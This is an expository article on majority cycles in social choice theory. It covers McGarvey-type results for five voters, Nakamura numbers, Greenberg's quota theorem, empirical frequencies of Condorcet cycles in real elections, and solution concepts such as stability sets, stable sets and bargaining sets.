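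The search took about 34 hours of single-core time on a laptop and covered about eleven billion partial profiles. None could be completed, so five voters cannot produce the Paley tournament on 23 alternatives. However, reversing any one of its 253 pairwise results gives a tournament that five voters can produce.

There are 37 tournaments on 23 alternatives with the same kind of balance, most of them without any symmetry, and five voters cannot produce any of them. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan then removed one alternative from such tournaments. They found eight tournaments on 22 alternatives that five voters cannot produce, and obtained a ninth by reversing one result. The most symmetric of the nine consists of two joined copies of the Paley tournament on 11 alternatives.

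They also showed that five voters can produce every tournament on twelve alternatives. They took each tournament on eleven alternatives and added a twelfth in all 2,048 possible ways, since it can win or lose against each of the other eleven. For every resulting tournament, they found a five-voter profile that produces it, with every majority three to two. The smallest tournament that five voters cannot produce therefore has between 13 and 22 alternatives.

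Five voters sometimes need wider majorities than these. They can produce the Paley tournament on 19 alternatives, but only if at least one result is four to one. No result in it can be unanimous, because every result belongs to a cycle of three. Five voters can cast at most ten supporting votes on such a cycle, so if one result took five, the other two would share at most five and could not both get three.

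It is not known whether the first failure comes at exactly 22 alternatives. Removing any alternative from one of the nine known examples leaves a tournament that five voters can produce, and the other searches on 21 alternatives also found no failure. But these searches covered only tournaments with special structure or close relatives of the known examples, a tiny part of the roughly 3 × 10⁴³ tournaments on 21 alternatives.

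### Machine-checked proofs

Counting the votes is enough to check that a profile produces a tournament, but a claim that no such profile exists is harder to trust, because a faulty search program could miss one. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan therefore produced machine-checkable proofs of four of their negative results. Three are that five voters cannot produce the Paley tournament on 23 alternatives or two of the tournaments on 22. The fourth is that five voters cannot produce the Paley tournament on 19 alternatives with every pairwise result three to two.

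For these proofs, they again divided the problem into cases by how the voters rank a few alternatives. For the Paley tournament on 23 alternatives, they used six alternatives instead of five, which left 343,896 cases after the symmetry reduction. A SAT solver showed that each case was impossible and recorded every step, and a separate program that shares no code with the solver checked those steps. Another checked proof confirms that the cases before the reduction cover every possibility. The work took almost 22 hours on eleven cores of a laptop.

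The machine did not check the symmetry arguments, so readers must rely on written proofs for them. One of the two certified tournaments on 22 alternatives has no symmetry. The only symmetry argument in its proof is that the voters can be listed in any order, so the upper limit of 22 depends on very little that a person had to verify.

### Rules other than simple majority

*Social Indeterminacy* (Kalai 2004) extends McGarvey's theorem to other rules that are monotonic, proper and strong. Such a rule can produce every tournament on a given set of alternatives if every voter's power is small enough. Any such rule without a veto player has a Nakamura number of three, so it can produce a cycle even without this condition.

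He measures power by the Shapley–Shubik index. If voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, a voter's index is the probability that they turn it from losing to winning by joining. In a committee of five that decides by majority, each member has an index of 1/5. In the earlier committee, where the chair needs only one ally and the other four can win only together, the chair is decisive when she joins second, third or fourth, so her index is 3/5 and the others have 1/10 each.

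Kalai's proof extends another of Condorcet's results, the jury theorem. Suppose one of two candidates is better, and each voter independently chooses that candidate with the same probability, greater than one half. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority elects the better candidate approaches one. Kalai proves that the same is true of a sequence of monotonic, proper and strong rules exactly when the largest index of any voter approaches zero.

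One can get from there to McGarvey's theorem by giving each voter a random ranking from McGarvey's profile. With four alternatives, seven of his twelve voters support each result, so each random voter supports it with probability 7/12. If every voter has little power, each comparison is then very likely to come out as intended. Once each of the six comparisons has a probability below 1/6 of going wrong, there is some chance that all six go right, so at least one profile produces the whole tournament.

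A large electorate does not guarantee that every cyclic pattern can occur if power stays concentrated. Suppose a million people vote but only five of the votes count, and those five decide by majority. Each of the five voters has an index of 1/5 however many others take part, and the nine tournaments on 22 alternatives can never occur. Small individual power is also not enough if the rule is not strong, because a quota above two thirds prevents cycles of three in an electorate of any size.

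In a summary of related work in *Social Choice*, Kalai considers voters whose rankings are completely random. He uses a different measure of power, the Banzhaf index, which is the probability that a voter is decisive when all the others vote by tossing a coin. If the largest Banzhaf index approaches zero as the electorate grows, the probability of each tournament stays above some fixed positive number. Under some rules, though not majority rule, all tournaments become almost equally likely.

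Kalai also asked how much McGarvey's theorem depends on voters having rankings. Shelah considers voters who choose between every two alternatives but whose choices may be cyclic. All voters follow the same pattern of choices, but each may rename the alternatives in any way. Majorities of such voters can produce every tournament unless the pattern is balanced, meaning that each alternative wins exactly half of its comparisons. A ranking is not balanced, since its first alternative wins all of its comparisons.

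Balanced voters can never make one alternative beat all the others. Each voter prefers any given alternative to exactly half of the others, so that alternative gets exactly half of the votes across all its comparisons and cannot have a majority in every one. With three alternatives, the only balanced patterns are the two cycles, a over b over c over a and its reverse. If an odd number of voters each have one of these cycles, the majority result is the more common one.

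## Restricted preferences and the frequency of cycles

Nakamura's theorem allows any profile of preferences. Five councillors deciding by majority are guaranteed an undominated alternative only when there are two alternatives, because with three they might hold the rotated rankings that produce a cycle. If the subject of the vote rules out those rankings, they are guaranteed an undominated alternative on a much longer agenda. If the rankings are possible but seldom occur in the proportions that a cycle requires, cycles will be rare.

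### Alternatives on a line

Suppose the councillors are deciding how many millions to spend on a library. Each has a favorite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are above or below it. Such preferences are *single-peaked*: the alternatives can be arranged along a line so that each voter prefers the nearer of any two alternatives on the same side of her favorite. She may rank alternatives on opposite sides in any order.

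| Councillor | Ranking of amounts, in millions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 5, 2, 1 |
| 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The middle favorite is three million, the favorite of councillor 3, who is the *median voter*. Councillors 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to any larger amount, because going above three million takes each of them further from their favorite. Councillors 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to any smaller amount for the same reason. So no other amount can beat it in a majority vote.

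This argument holds for any number of amounts on the agenda, even infinitely many, as long as each councillor has a favorite. With an even number of councillors there are two middle favorites, and no amount can win an absolute majority against either. Duncan Black published this result, the median voter theorem, in 1948.

The median has to be taken from the voters' favorites among the options on the agenda. Miller instead uses the voters' ideal points on the whole line, and the median voter he identifies this way can be on the losing side when preferences are lopsided. Suppose the ideal amounts are 1, 3.9, 4, 5 and 7 million, but only three and six million are on offer. The voter at 4 may prefer three million, while the voter at 3.9 strongly dislikes underspending and prefers six. Six million then wins by three votes to two, although the voter with the median ideal prefers three.

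Single-peaked preferences ensure a nonempty core under any monotonic and proper rule, not just majority rule, which Black's theorem covers. This follows from Nakamura's 1975 result on Dummett and Farquharson's condition.

### The rankings a cycle needs

Given any three amounts, no voter ranks the middle one last, which is enough to prevent a majority cycle among them. To see why, suppose that voters have linear orders and that a beats b and b beats c. Voters with the ranking a, b, c support both results, voters with the ranking c, b, a oppose both, and everyone else supports one and opposes the other. Both results can therefore hold only if more voters have the ranking a, b, c than its reverse.

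If c also beats a, the same reasoning applies to the other pairs of neighboring links. The cycle needs more voters ranking b, c, a than a, c, b, and more ranking c, a, b than b, a, c. So each of the three rotations must have at least one voter. The opposite cycle needs the other three rankings, which are also rotations of one another.

Each alternative comes last in one ranking of each set. If there is an alternative that nobody ranks last, both sets are incomplete and neither cycle can occur. The same is true if there is an alternative that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second. Amartya Sen called these conditions *value restriction* in 1966, and Miller gives examples of how each might arise.

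| Nobody ranks the alternative | Example |
|---|---|
| last | a centrist proposal between a left-wing and a right-wing one |
| first | the middle of three sites for a garbage dump on a road, when all residents want it as far away as possible |
| second | a distinctive candidate running against two who are nearly identical |

With more than three alternatives and an odd number of voters, no majority cycle can occur if every set of three alternatives meets one of the conditions, because a tournament with a cycle always contains a cycle of three. Different sets of three can meet different conditions.

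In a large electorate, every ranking will probably have at least one voter, so these conditions are unlikely to hold exactly. Two voters with opposite rankings cancel each other out, so removing them changes no margin. After all such pairs are removed, there is a cycle exactly when the remaining voters hold all three rotations of one ranking, with fewer than half holding each. Condorcet's sixty voters, for example, reduce to forty, with 15, 17 and 8 holding the three rotations. Ten more voters with the ranking held by the 17 would have given it 27 of the remaining fifty votes, and there would have been no cycle.

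### Policies with several dimensions

If the councillors must decide how much to spend on a library and how much on a park, each policy is a point in a plane and the median voter theorem no longer applies. It still makes sense to require that preferences be *convex*, which means that a voter who likes two policies at least as much as a third also likes any mixture of the two at least as much as the third.

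Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, found the quota that such preferences require. His policy space has d dimensions and is convex and compact, meaning that it contains every mixture of its points, is bounded and includes its boundary. Voters' preferences are convex and continuous, so that a small change in policy does not suddenly reverse a strict preference. Under a quota rule, the core is nonempty at every such profile if and only if

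q > dn / (d + 1).

Schofield (1984), in *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets*, extended the guarantee to other rules without veto players. He proved that if d is at most the Nakamura number minus two, there are no local cycles (roughly, cycles made of arbitrarily small policy changes) and there is a local equilibrium (a policy that no winning coalition wants to change slightly). Neither result requires convex preferences. If preferences are convex, there is a policy that no other policy, near or far, dominates.

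For quota rules, the two conditions are equivalent. The Nakamura number, n/(n − q) rounded up, is at least d + 2 exactly when n/(n − q) > d + 1, which rearranges to Greenberg's inequality. An assembly of 100 needs the following quotas.

| Dimensions | Nakamura number needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 51 |
| 2 | 4 | 67 |
| 3 | 5 | 76 |
| 4 | 6 | 81 |
| 9 | 11 | 91 |

Majority rule therefore guarantees an undominated policy in one dimension but usually not in two. An electorate of four is again the exception, provided voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal points. If the four ideal points form a convex quadrilateral, no three voters can agree to leave the point where its diagonals cross. If one ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, that point is undominated.

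Other electorates can still have an undominated point in the plane, but only by coincidence. With five voters, there is one if one voter's ideal point is in the center and the others are in pairs on opposite sides of it, an arrangement named after the economist Charles Plott. *The generic existence of a core for q-rules* shows that shifting one voter's ideal point slightly is enough to make a majority prefer another point to the center. In 1979 Richard McKelvey showed that without such symmetry, majority cycles can extend across the whole space.

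Dividing money is the extreme case. The possible divisions among n people have n − 1 dimensions, because the other shares determine the last one. Greenberg's inequality then requires more than n − 1 votes, which means unanimity. This fits the earlier example, in which five partners returned to their original division of ten coins after five votes of four to one.

### Why d dimensions behave like d + 1 alternatives

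A policy space contains infinitely many alternatives, yet it has the same limit as an agenda of only d + 1 alternatives. The reason is easiest to see when voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points.

1. Suppose everyone in a winning coalition prefers y to x. All their ideal points are then on y's side of the boundary halfway between x and y, so x is outside the smallest convex region that contains those points. A policy that is inside this region for every winning coalition is therefore undominated.
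2. If the Nakamura number is at least d + 2, any d + 1 winning coalitions have a voter in common. Her ideal point lies in all d + 1 of their regions.
3. By a theorem of the mathematician Eduard Helly, if every d + 1 of a finite collection of convex regions in d dimensions have a point in common, then so do all of them. The regions of all the winning coalitions therefore share a point, and that point is in the core.

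The finite proof also had to take one coalition for each alternative and find a voter who belonged to all of them. In d dimensions, Helly's theorem means that checking d + 1 coalitions at a time is enough.

We can make the match exact by placing r alternatives at the corners of a *simplex*, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. The simplex has r − 1 dimensions, and the points inside it represent mixtures of the alternatives. Requiring r − 1 to be at most the Nakamura number minus two is the same as requiring r to be smaller than the Nakamura number, which is Nakamura's condition. Greenberg used his theorem to derive the quota needed for a finite agenda.

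The simplex also shows why the guarantee stops there. If r equals the Nakamura number, some r winning coalitions have no common member, and we can assign one to each corner of a simplex with equal sides. We then place each voter's ideal point at a corner whose coalition excludes her. No policy lies on every face of the simplex, so any policy is off the face opposite some corner. Moving the policy straight onto that face brings it closer to all the other corners, where the members of the first corner's coalition have their ideal points. That coalition therefore prefers the new policy, so every policy is dominated. With three voters deciding by majority, the ideal points form a triangle, and two voters can always agree on a change.

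This guarantee is weaker than the one for single-peaked preferences, because the agenda must contain the mixtures. Suppose four voters decide by majority and the only alternatives are the corners of a square. Any ranking of the corners is compatible with convex preferences over the whole square, so the voters can have the four rotated rankings that produce a cycle of four, which leaves the core empty. If the points in between are added to the agenda, Greenberg's theorem guarantees that one of them is undominated.

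### The 64% rule

The profiles that make Greenberg's quota necessary divide the voters into separate camps, one at each corner. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, rule out such electorates and find that a much lower quota is enough. Under their conditions, however many dimensions there are, no proposal can get 64% of the votes against the favorite policy of the *mean voter*, the voter whose characteristics are the average of everyone's.

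They also restrict how voters are distributed. In the simplest case, voters prefer policies closer to their ideal points, and the density of these points is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function. A uniform distribution over a convex region meets this condition, as does a normal distribution, but a distribution with two separate peaks does not.

For example, suppose a very large number of voters have ideal points spread evenly over a triangle. The mean voter's ideal point is the triangle's center of gravity. A rival proposal attracts only the voters on its side of the line halfway between it and the center. No straight line through the center of gravity leaves more than 5/9 of a triangle on one side, and the halfway line is closer to the rival, so the rival gets less than 5/9 of the votes. If the voters were instead divided equally among the three corners, a rival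 could get two thirds.

For an even spread over any convex region in d dimensions, the corresponding limit is 1 − (d/(d + 1))ᵈ.

| Dimensions | Greenberg's threshold for any distribution | Limit for an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 9 | 90% | 61.3% |

As the number of dimensions grows, Greenberg's threshold approaches 100%, while the other limit approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. This 63.2% ceiling also applies to all log-concave distributions, which explains the 64% figure. In a large electorate, a 64% rule has a Nakamura number of only three, so without the assumption about voters, it guarantees an undominated alternative only when there are two alternatives or when the alternatives lie in one dimension.

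### How often random rankings produce a cycle

If three voters each choose one of the six rankings of three alternatives, there are 6³, or 216, possible profiles. For a to beat b, b to beat c and c to beat a, the voters must hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, one each, which can happen in six ways. The opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

This fraction is also the probability of a cycle under *impartial culture*, the standard model in which voters choose their rankings independently and all rankings are equally likely. *Voting Paradoxes and Group Coherence* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2011) compares models of this kind to drawing colored balls from an urn, where each color stands for a ranking and each ball is returned before the next draw. As the electorate grows, the probability of a cycle among three alternatives rises to about 8.77%.

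The limit comes from calculating how often one alternative beats both of the others. On average, a third of the voters rank a first and support it in both comparisons, a third rank it last and oppose it in both, and a third split their support. The two margins therefore have a correlation of 1/3. In a large electorate they follow a normal distribution, and the probability that both are positive is

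1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.3041.

The same is true of b and c, so the probability that one of the three beats both others is about 0.9123. The remaining 0.0877 is the probability of a cycle.

With more alternatives, an election is more likely to have no Condorcet winner. Miller gives limits of about 50% for 11 alternatives and 85% for 50, and the probability approaches one as the number of alternatives grows. His explanation is that all tournaments become about equally likely in a large random electorate. This cannot be exactly right, because two of the eight tournaments on three alternatives are cycles, which would make the probability of a cycle 25% instead of 8.77%.

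These figures depend on the rankings having exactly equal probabilities. If the ranking a, b, c is slightly more likely than c, b, a and the other four remain equally likely, in a large enough electorate a almost certainly beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. If voters instead choose only among the rankings (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), with equal probability, a cycle is almost certain. The model is therefore of little use for an electorate whose opinions have any consistent pattern.

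Miller calls impartial culture a worst-case analysis, though the second example shows that this is not strictly true. He expects fewer cycles in practice because even a slight tendency toward single-peaked preferences makes them much less likely. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, by Regenwetter and colleagues, uses distributions from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States instead of impartial culture. Random samples from these surveys rarely produced cycles. A sample was always more likely to get the population's majority preferences wrong than to produce a cycle.

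### Cycles in real elections

Elections in which voters rank the candidates provide more direct evidence. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how many such elections had a Condorcet winner.

| Elections | Number | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
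| Australia, 2015–2023 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

The American data include 28 elections of American Psychological Association officers, and the rest were for public office. The averages for the online polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, about a quarter of large elections with five candidates would have no Condorcet winner, a far larger share than in any of the three sets of official elections.

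An election can lack a Condorcet winner without having a cycle, because two candidates may tie. Todd and Volić mark two of the fourteen Scottish cases as ties. Ties are probably much more common in the online polls, which have few voters. If ten people toss coins to choose between two options, they tie about a quarter of the time. So 26% is only an upper limit on how often the polls had a cycle that left every option beaten. The counts also leave out any cycles among candidates who all lost to a Condorcet winner.

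Both American exceptions were genuine cycles. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with about 10,000 voters, Cam Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73 votes, Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15, and Arab beat Gordon by 225. Each of the three also beat both remaining candidates. Sixteen more voters who preferred Arab to Worlobah would have made Arab the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

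National elections rarely collect full rankings, so *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, counting equal ratings as indifference. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left every party beaten. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but this cycle disappeared when they weighted respondents to correct for underrepresented groups. They found cycles among alternatives below a Condorcet winner only four times. Across all the elections, five of the 8,099 sets of three alternatives formed a cycle.

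They checked whether sampling error could be hiding cycles by drawing 10,000 new samples from the responses for each election. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no sample produced a cycle. The results cover respondents' reported preferences among national parties or presidential candidates, so they do not show how often cycles occur among candidates in local districts.

Some other collections of rankings have more cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats many kinds of data as elections, including sports results and rankings of cities. In 86% of these elections, one alternative beat all the others. In another 8%, at least one alternative was unbeaten but tied with another, and in the remaining 6%, every alternative lost to another. For the city rankings, the figures were 37%, 28% and 35%.

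Cycles appear more often in older studies than in recent election data, partly because researchers are more likely to write about an election if it has one. Gehrlein and Lepelley point out this bias in their survey of the literature, which lists 37 studies. Of the 20 studies that examined a single election, ten found no Condorcet winner. The other 17 covered 139 elections, of which only 15 (11%) lacked one.

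They also describe a study by Nicolaus Tideman of 87 elections, most of them run by the Electoral Reform Society of Great Britain and Ireland. In 61 of these elections, the majority results formed a complete ranking, possibly with ties. Cycles were rare when there were few candidates, and those that occurred tended to involve small majorities and candidates near the middle of the overall order. Such cycles often leave the core nonempty.

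### Why narrow majorities seldom produce cycles

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to political ideology. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale, and they seldom ranked the party in the middle last. In the 2017 Dutch election, for instance, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences among three leading parties: the centrist D66, the conservative VVD and the green GroenLinks.

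The same election shows that pairwise results can be close without a cycle being likely. Among the 938 respondents, D66 beat the VVD by only 15 votes and the VVD beat GroenLinks by only eight. Reversing both results would create a cycle if D66 still beat GroenLinks. But a new respondent helps to reverse both only if they rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, and only 50 of the 938 had this ranking. Barbaro and Kurella calculate that it would take 16 new respondents with this ranking to create a cycle, and the chance of drawing 16 in a row is practically zero. Other combinations of new respondents could also produce a cycle, but are even less likely.

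There may be an unbeaten party even when no party beats all the others. Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis's 2025 study of 196 parliamentary elections, which found a strict Condorcet winner in only a small minority of elections but at least one unbeaten party in every election.

### Cycles over money and legislation

Majority cycles are less likely in elections between parties, because voters tend to judge the parties along one or a few ideological lines. When people vote on how to divide something among themselves, their conflicting interests can't be represented on a line. Miller gives an example in which three voters divide ten units.

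| Division | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 5 | 3 |

If all three voters want more for themselves, y beats x, z beats y, and x beats z. He argues that when any division is possible, every majority preference between two divisions belongs to such a cycle of three divisions.

Cycles can also arise when legislators combine separate issues. Suppose three councillors are voting on a road and a school, and no one's opinion of either project depends on whether the other goes ahead. Councillor 1 wants both. Councillor 2 wants only the road, councillor 3 wants only the school, and each cares more about stopping the other project than about getting their own. Each project has a majority in favor, but councillors 2 and 3 would rather have neither project than both. If councillor 1 cares more about the road, then both projects beat the road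 alone, the road alone beats the school alone, the school alone beats neither, and neither beats both.

The political scientist William Riker claimed to have found cycles like this in legislatures. In a well-known example from the US Congress in the 1950s, Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to deny federal school funds to states that practiced racial discrimination. According to Miller, the main groups ranked the options as follows.

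| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | amended bill | original bill | no bill |
| Southern Democrats | original bill | no bill | amended bill |
| Republicans | no bill | amended bill | original bill |

None of the groups had a majority, so the amended bill beat the original, the original beat no bill, and no bill beat the amended one. Riker argued that politicians often create such cycles deliberately by introducing amendments or misrepresenting their preferences. But Gehrlein and Lepelley note that researchers have also found cycles with no sign of manipulation, and Gerry Mackie disputed many of Riker's examples in 2003. Such disputes are hard to settle because legislators vote yes or no on one motion at a time, which seldom reveals their full rankings.

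## Choosing when every alternative is dominated

If a cycle leaves every alternative dominated, the group still has to choose something. The core without majority dissatisfaction is empty in this case, because it is always part of the ordinary core. Other solutions disregard some dominations, so they can include alternatives that the core excludes. Condorcet's cycle is a convenient test for them. Voter 1 ranks the alternatives a, b, c, voter 2 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b, so a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

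### Voters who look one step ahead

Suppose a is the current choice and the group votes on replacing it with c. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. But if c wins, voters 1 and 2 can replace it with b, which voter 3 likes less than a. If voter 3 does not want to risk that, she votes to keep a.

*Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule* (Rubinstein, 1980) defines the *stability set* for voters who are this cautious. In its model, y replaces x only if every member of some winning coalition prefers y to x and none of them prefers x to any alternative that dominates y. The stability set contains every alternative that no other can replace. Rubinstein compares this to a parliament in which the lower house votes on a change and the upper house may then amend it, so members of the lower house consider the possible amendment before they vote.

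In Condorcet's cycle, each possible replacement has a supporter who fears the alternative that would replace it in turn, so the stability set is {a, b, c}. All three alternatives are stable, but the group has no guidance on which to choose.

Rubinstein proves that the stability set is never empty for any finite number of alternatives if all voters have linear orders. In the proof, he assumes that two alternatives cannot dominate each other and picks an alternative that the fewest others dominate.

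1. Suppose that y dominates x, and let S be a winning coalition whose members all prefer y to x.
2. At least as many alternatives dominate y as dominate x. Since y dominates x but not itself, some alternative z must dominate y without dominating x.
3. If everyone in S preferred z to x, then z would dominate x. So some member of S prefers x to z, and she will not support y.

On an infinite agenda the stability set can be empty, for example when everyone prefers larger whole numbers to smaller ones. Rubinstein shows that it is nonempty if each voter has a linear order in which every set of alternatives has a favorite. Under absolute majority rule, it is also nonempty if the policy space is bounded and preferences are continuous and strictly convex, whatever the number of dimensions. Greenberg's theorem, by contrast, requires a higher quota for each added dimension to guarantee a nonempty core.

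### What indifference changes

The last step of the proof requires linear orders, which rule out indifference. Without them, a member of S who does not prefer z to x might be indifferent between the two, and so have no reason to hesitate. The stability set can then be empty for five voters who decide by majority.

| Voter | First | Tied for second | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | c, e | b | a |
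| 2 | e | a, d | c | b |
| 3 | a | b, e | d | c |
| 4 | b | a, c | e | d |
| 5 | c | b, d | a | e |

Here b beats a, c beats b, d beats c, e beats d and a beats e, each by three votes to two, and every other pair ties. Voters 1, 4 and 5 can replace a with b. Only c could then replace b. Voters 1 and 5 prefer c to a, and voter 4 is indifferent between them, so none of the three would end up worse off than under a. The same is true at every other point in the cycle.

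Le Breton and Salles studied when this cannot happen in *The stability set of voting games* (1990) and, according to Kumabe and Mihara, found a sufficient condition in terms of the Nakamura number, ν. Reasoning like Nakamura's shows that the stability set is nonempty at every profile of rankings with ties if there are at most 2ν − 3 alternatives.

If the set is empty, some alternatives x₁ to xₖ form a cycle in which each can be replaced by the next. Let Lⱼ be the coalition that replaces xⱼ with xⱼ₊₁. Its members prefer xⱼ₊₁ to xⱼ, and because xⱼ₊₂ dominates xⱼ₊₁, they also like xⱼ₊₂ at least as much as xⱼ. If a voter belonged to enough of these coalitions, their preferences would form a cycle, mostly in steps of two, with at least one strict preference, which is impossible for a ranking. With k = 5, for example, a voter in L₁, L₂ and L₄ would prefer x₂ to x₁, like x₄ at least as much as x₂,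 and like x₁ at least as much as x₄. In general, this takes ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 coalitions. These coalitions have no common member, so there are at least ν of them, and k must be at least 2ν − 2.

For the committee of five, the condition covers three alternatives under majority rule and seven if four votes are necessary, compared with two and four for the core. The condition is not exact, because four alternatives are also safe under majority rule. A cycle of four would need four coalitions of at least three members, or twelve places in all, but no voter could belong to three of them, so five voters could fill only ten places. *On the Chacteristic Numbers of Voting Games* (Merlin and Martin, 2006) gives a bound for all proper rules that is at least as large as Le Breton and Salles's for quota rules. Kumabe and Mihara credit the exact condition to Andjiga and Moyouwou.

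Voters can also look further ahead. Diffo Lambo, Tchantcho and Moulen (2009) note in *A core of voting games with improved foresight* that if voters consider enough future votes, some alternative is always stable, even when voters can be indifferent, but that the set of stable alternatives may be unduly large. The paper makes this set smaller, without emptying it, by assuming that voters expect others to look ahead too.

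### When caution protects a bad alternative

Rubinstein points out that the stability set can contain an alternative even though everyone prefers another. Suppose three voters decide by majority.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | d, c, b, a, e |
| 2 | e, d, b, a, c |
| 3 | c, b, a, e, d |

All three voters prefer b to a. But c and d both beat b. Voter 2 fears ending up with c and voter 3 fears ending up with d, so only voter 1 is willing to support b. The group also cannot move from a to c, because d beats c and voter 3 fears d. Nor can it move from a to d, because e beats d and voter 1 fears e. So a is in the stability set.

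Voter 2 could instead reason that, since c beats both a and b, keeping a may not protect her from c, so she might as well support b. Rubinstein concedes that his definition leaves out this reasoning. As Kumabe and Mihara note, the core without majority dissatisfaction never contains an alternative that is worse for everyone than another, but it may be empty.

### Stable sets

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *stable sets* judge a group of alternatives together. A set is stable if it meets two conditions:

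- internal stability: no alternative in the set dominates another in the set;
- external stability: some alternative in the set dominates each alternative outside it.

If voter 1 chairs the earlier board that cannot act without its chair, and the voters have Condorcet's rankings, then a dominates b, b dominates c, and there are no other dominance relations. The core is {a}, and the only stable set is {a, c}. The stable set can include c, although b dominates it, because a dominates b and so excludes b from the set.

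Under majority rule, the same three rankings have no stable set. The set {a} fails because a does not dominate c, and {b} and {c} fail in the same way. Any larger set fails because one of its members dominates another. Whenever the pairwise results form a tournament, a stable set can contain only one alternative, which must beat all the others. So when every alternative is dominated, a stable set can exist only if some comparisons are undecided.

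Muto proves that on a finite agenda, there is exactly one stable set at every profile if and only if the core is nonempty at every profile, so the limit on the number of alternatives is again Nakamura's. If there are no cycles, the stable set must include the whole core, because only dominated alternatives can be left out. It must then exclude everything the core dominates, include whatever is undominated among the rest, and so on until every alternative is settled. If the agenda is long enough for a cycle, Muto uses the shortest one the rule can produce. There is no stable set when its length is odd, as in Condorcet's example, and there are two when it is even, each containing every second alternative in the cycle. For the four voters with rotated rankings of a, b, c and d, the stable sets are {a, c} and {b, d}.

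If the only requirement is that at least one stable set exists, the limit rises by at most one alternative. For a proper rule without a veto player, Muto finds that a stable set exists at every profile exactly when the number of alternatives is below the Nakamura number, or equal to it and even. Moses Richardson proved that a stable set exists when there are no cycles of odd length. If the number of alternatives equals the Nakamura number, any cycle must contain all of them, so an even number rules out odd cycles. Four voters deciding by majority therefore always have a stable set with four alternatives, but they may have none with five, as in the earlier profile whose only dominations form a cycle of five.

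### Objections and counterobjections

Bargaining sets disregard a majority's objection to an outcome if another majority could answer it. In *Bargaining Sets of Majority Voting Games*, Holzman, Peleg and Sudhölter (2007) study two versions, with voters who rank the alternatives without ties. Each voter gets some benefit from every alternative, set at zero for the one she ranks last. Only the order of these benefits matters. An outcome consists of an alternative and the amount of benefit, possibly zero, that each voter gives up. Nobody else receives what a voter gives up. Holzman and colleagues compare giving up benefit to contributing to a candidate's campaign to secure the candidate's election. An outcome must also be efficient, meaning that no alternative would give every voter more.

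In the version proposed by Andreu Mas-Colell, a majority objects to an outcome by proposing an alternative that makes at least one of its members better off and none worse off. A different majority can make a counterobjection by proposing another alternative. Any of its members who joined the objection must get at least what the objection offered them, the others must get at least what the original outcome gives them, and at least one member must get more than this minimum. The *Mas-Colell bargaining set* contains the outcomes for which every objection has a counterobjection.

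In Condorcet's cycle, simply choosing a does not meet this test. Voters 2 and 3 can object with c, and voter 1 has no answer. She could win over voter 3 only by offering c, voter 3's favorite, and voter 2 only by offering b, which voter 1 likes less than a. If the group chooses a but voter 1 gives up enough to be no better off than with b, she can answer the same objection by proposing b with voter 2, who prefers it to c. The other objections also have answers, so this outcome is in the bargaining set. By symmetry, so are the outcomes in which the group chooses b or c and the voter who ranks it first makes the same sacrifice.

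In the older *Aumann–Davis–Maschler bargaining set*, a member of the objecting coalition directs the objection at a particular voter outside it, and every member of that coalition must gain. The targeted voter must answer with a coalition that includes her but not the objector. As in Mas-Colell's version, members of the answering coalition who took part in the objection must get at least what it offered them, and the others at least what the original outcome gives them, but here nobody has to get more. In Condorcet's cycle, such objections are unanswerable as long as any voter keeps any benefit, so the only outcome in this set leaves every voter at zero. That outcome is efficient in the required sense, because each alternative is some voter's last choice and so cannot make everyone better off, but it does not help in choosing among the alternatives.

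### From three alternatives to six

Holzman and colleagues prove that under majority rule, the Aumann–Davis–Maschler set is nonempty with up to three alternatives but may be empty with four. Their example is Condorcet's cycle with a fourth alternative, d, that everyone ranks third. Leaving everyone at zero is no longer efficient, because d would give each voter more. So at least one voter must get at least as much as d would give her. Suppose voter 1 does, and the group chooses a or d. Voter 2 can then object against her by proposing c with voter 3. Voter 1 cannot win voter 3 over with anything but c, which voter 1 ranks last. A similar objection defeats every other efficient outcome.

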